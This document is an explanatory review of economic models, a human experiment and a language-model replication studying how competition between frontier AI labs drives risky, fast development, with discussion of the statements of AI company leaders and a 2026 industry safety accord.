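Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress for a year, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead of half a year's work before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that a long enough delay in detecting racing can make restraint unstable, unless racing is dangerous enough. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that secrecy makes restraint easier, because teams in their model cannot reward a rival for slowing down.

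### How much of the hurry comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates labs' desire to win from their neglect of harm to rivals. In the model, three identical labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the final payoff of all three. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

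Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the total hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe, before a lab accepts it. Under a rule that bound all three labs, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the total hazard by 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 0.083. Of that, 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize, 0.005 from neglect of harm to rivals, and the rest from ordinary impatience.

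In Gan's model, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, then set the strength of the contest to match that assumed pace. The model therefore offers a reason labs might race that fast, but it is not evidence that they do.

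Because the labs are identical, Gan's main results do not separate leaders from laggards, but the payoff formula also covers unequal labs. Let p be a lab's chance of winning, Π the prize and B what each lab keeps without it. The contest's reward for arriving a month earlier, as a share of the lab's expected payoff, is then

0.075 × p(1 − p)Π / (Πp + B).

In the baseline, Π is three times B. The reward is 2.5 percent for a lab level with both rivals and about 2.1 percent for one a year ahead of or behind them. The pressure to hurry is therefore strongest in a close race, and it is no stronger for a lab that is behind than for one that is ahead by the same amount.

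The models also differ on what happens if one lab deliberately falls back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down when a firm credibly commits to slowing down. In Gan's model, when a lab falls back slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough relative to B, and otherwise they speed up.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of online participants play as companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose between Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player with the most steps won 100 units (£2), and players who tied split the prize.

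Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more per round than Safe, whatever the opponent did. But players who won or tied risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Choosing Unsafe always brings more progress in this game, so it is not a pure gamble. The rules also give players who are behind a financial reason to choose it. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds with a cap of 90 percent, and a player who is certain to win has chosen Unsafe four times. A fifth Unsafe choice raises her risk of a setback from 40 to 50 percent and lowers her expected earnings by about 11 units. A player who is certain to lose faces no setback, so choosing Unsafe earns her the extra 1.4 units. Even players with no fear of falling behind should therefore take more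 risk when far behind than when safely ahead, at least under the two higher caps.

Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's main preregistered predictions held up. Players chose Unsafe about equally often with caps of 60 and 90 percent, and their attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict their behavior. The researchers added the 10 percent cap later. From the second round on, players under that cap chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent under each of the other caps, so the size of the risk had some effect.

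The result in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 participants. The next table shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed for each step a player was ahead, using the version of the analysis that also accounts for the player's first choice.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both players chose Safe | −26% |
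| Player chose Safe, opponent chose Unsafe | −8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent chose Safe | +19% |
| Both players chose Unsafe | +23% |

Only the first row clearly fits the title. Its p-value is 0.048, just below the usual limit of 0.05, and it rises to 0.113 when the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect is reversed, and those further behind were less likely to choose it again. The difference between the first and third rows is statistically significant with or without the first choice. In simpler versions of the analysis that estimate one effect for all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference is not significant.

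The title therefore claims more than the data support. However, there could still be a real effect that the data do not show. Players who prefer Unsafe tend to be ahead because they have chosen it before, so leaders look bold even if being ahead makes people cautious. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their estimates do not show cause and effect. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would remove this problem.

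The opponent's last move was a better predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In the simpler versions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled after the opponent chose it, even with the gap between the players held constant. This looks more like imitation or retaliation than a response to being behind.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of how strategies spread through a population, and it reproduces the differences between the three caps. The model has four strategies: always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the opponent, and start with Unsafe and then copy the opponent. None of them depends on who is ahead, so the model's success is not evidence that falling behind matters.

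### The same race played by language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people.

The models also differed in what best predicted their choices. The best predictor was the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the opponent's last move for both Claude Sonnet 5 and people. Two of the Gemini models responded mostly to the cap on the setback risk.

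In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues compared how two of the models behaved when leading and when in last place. In some races, they also told the models to adopt a particular attitude to risk.

| Attitude in the instructions | GPT-5-nano, leading | GPT-5-nano, last | GPT-5.4-nano, leading | GPT-5.4-nano, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 33.1% | 83.6% | 86.5% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 12.1% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
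| Moderate | 40.7% | 32.8% | 95.7% | 91.4% |
| Risk-seeking | 63.2% | 50.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often in last place, as the falling-behind account predicts. With moderate or risk-seeking instructions, it chose Unsafe more often when leading. Pham and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because frequent Unsafe choices put a player in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data. Rank made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices, although two of its last-place figures are based on fewer than 20 choices.

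A model may also choose a move without understanding the state of the race. Pham and colleagues tested this understanding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a round changed the race only 22 percent of the time. The test does not show how well the seven followed the game, so their responses to rank may not reflect a considered strategy.

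### What developers have said and done

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that frontier AI companies neglect research on catastrophic risks, and cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. A firm might rush its tests because it leads but has a close rival, or because it is behind and trying to catch up. Telling these cases apart requires knowing where the firm stood when it shortened the tests and whether a rival's progress was the reason. The word "leading" does not establish the firm's position, because it could describe several firms at the frontier.

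Fudenberg and Koh recount that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable deal would be very hard to reach. These statements fit a race between near equals, in which each would slow down if the others did, but they do not suggest that either company was taking risks because it was behind.

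On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, labs offset part of the benefit of such safety measures by racing faster. If every lab had to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the share it used to make AI more capable would rise from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule on speed.
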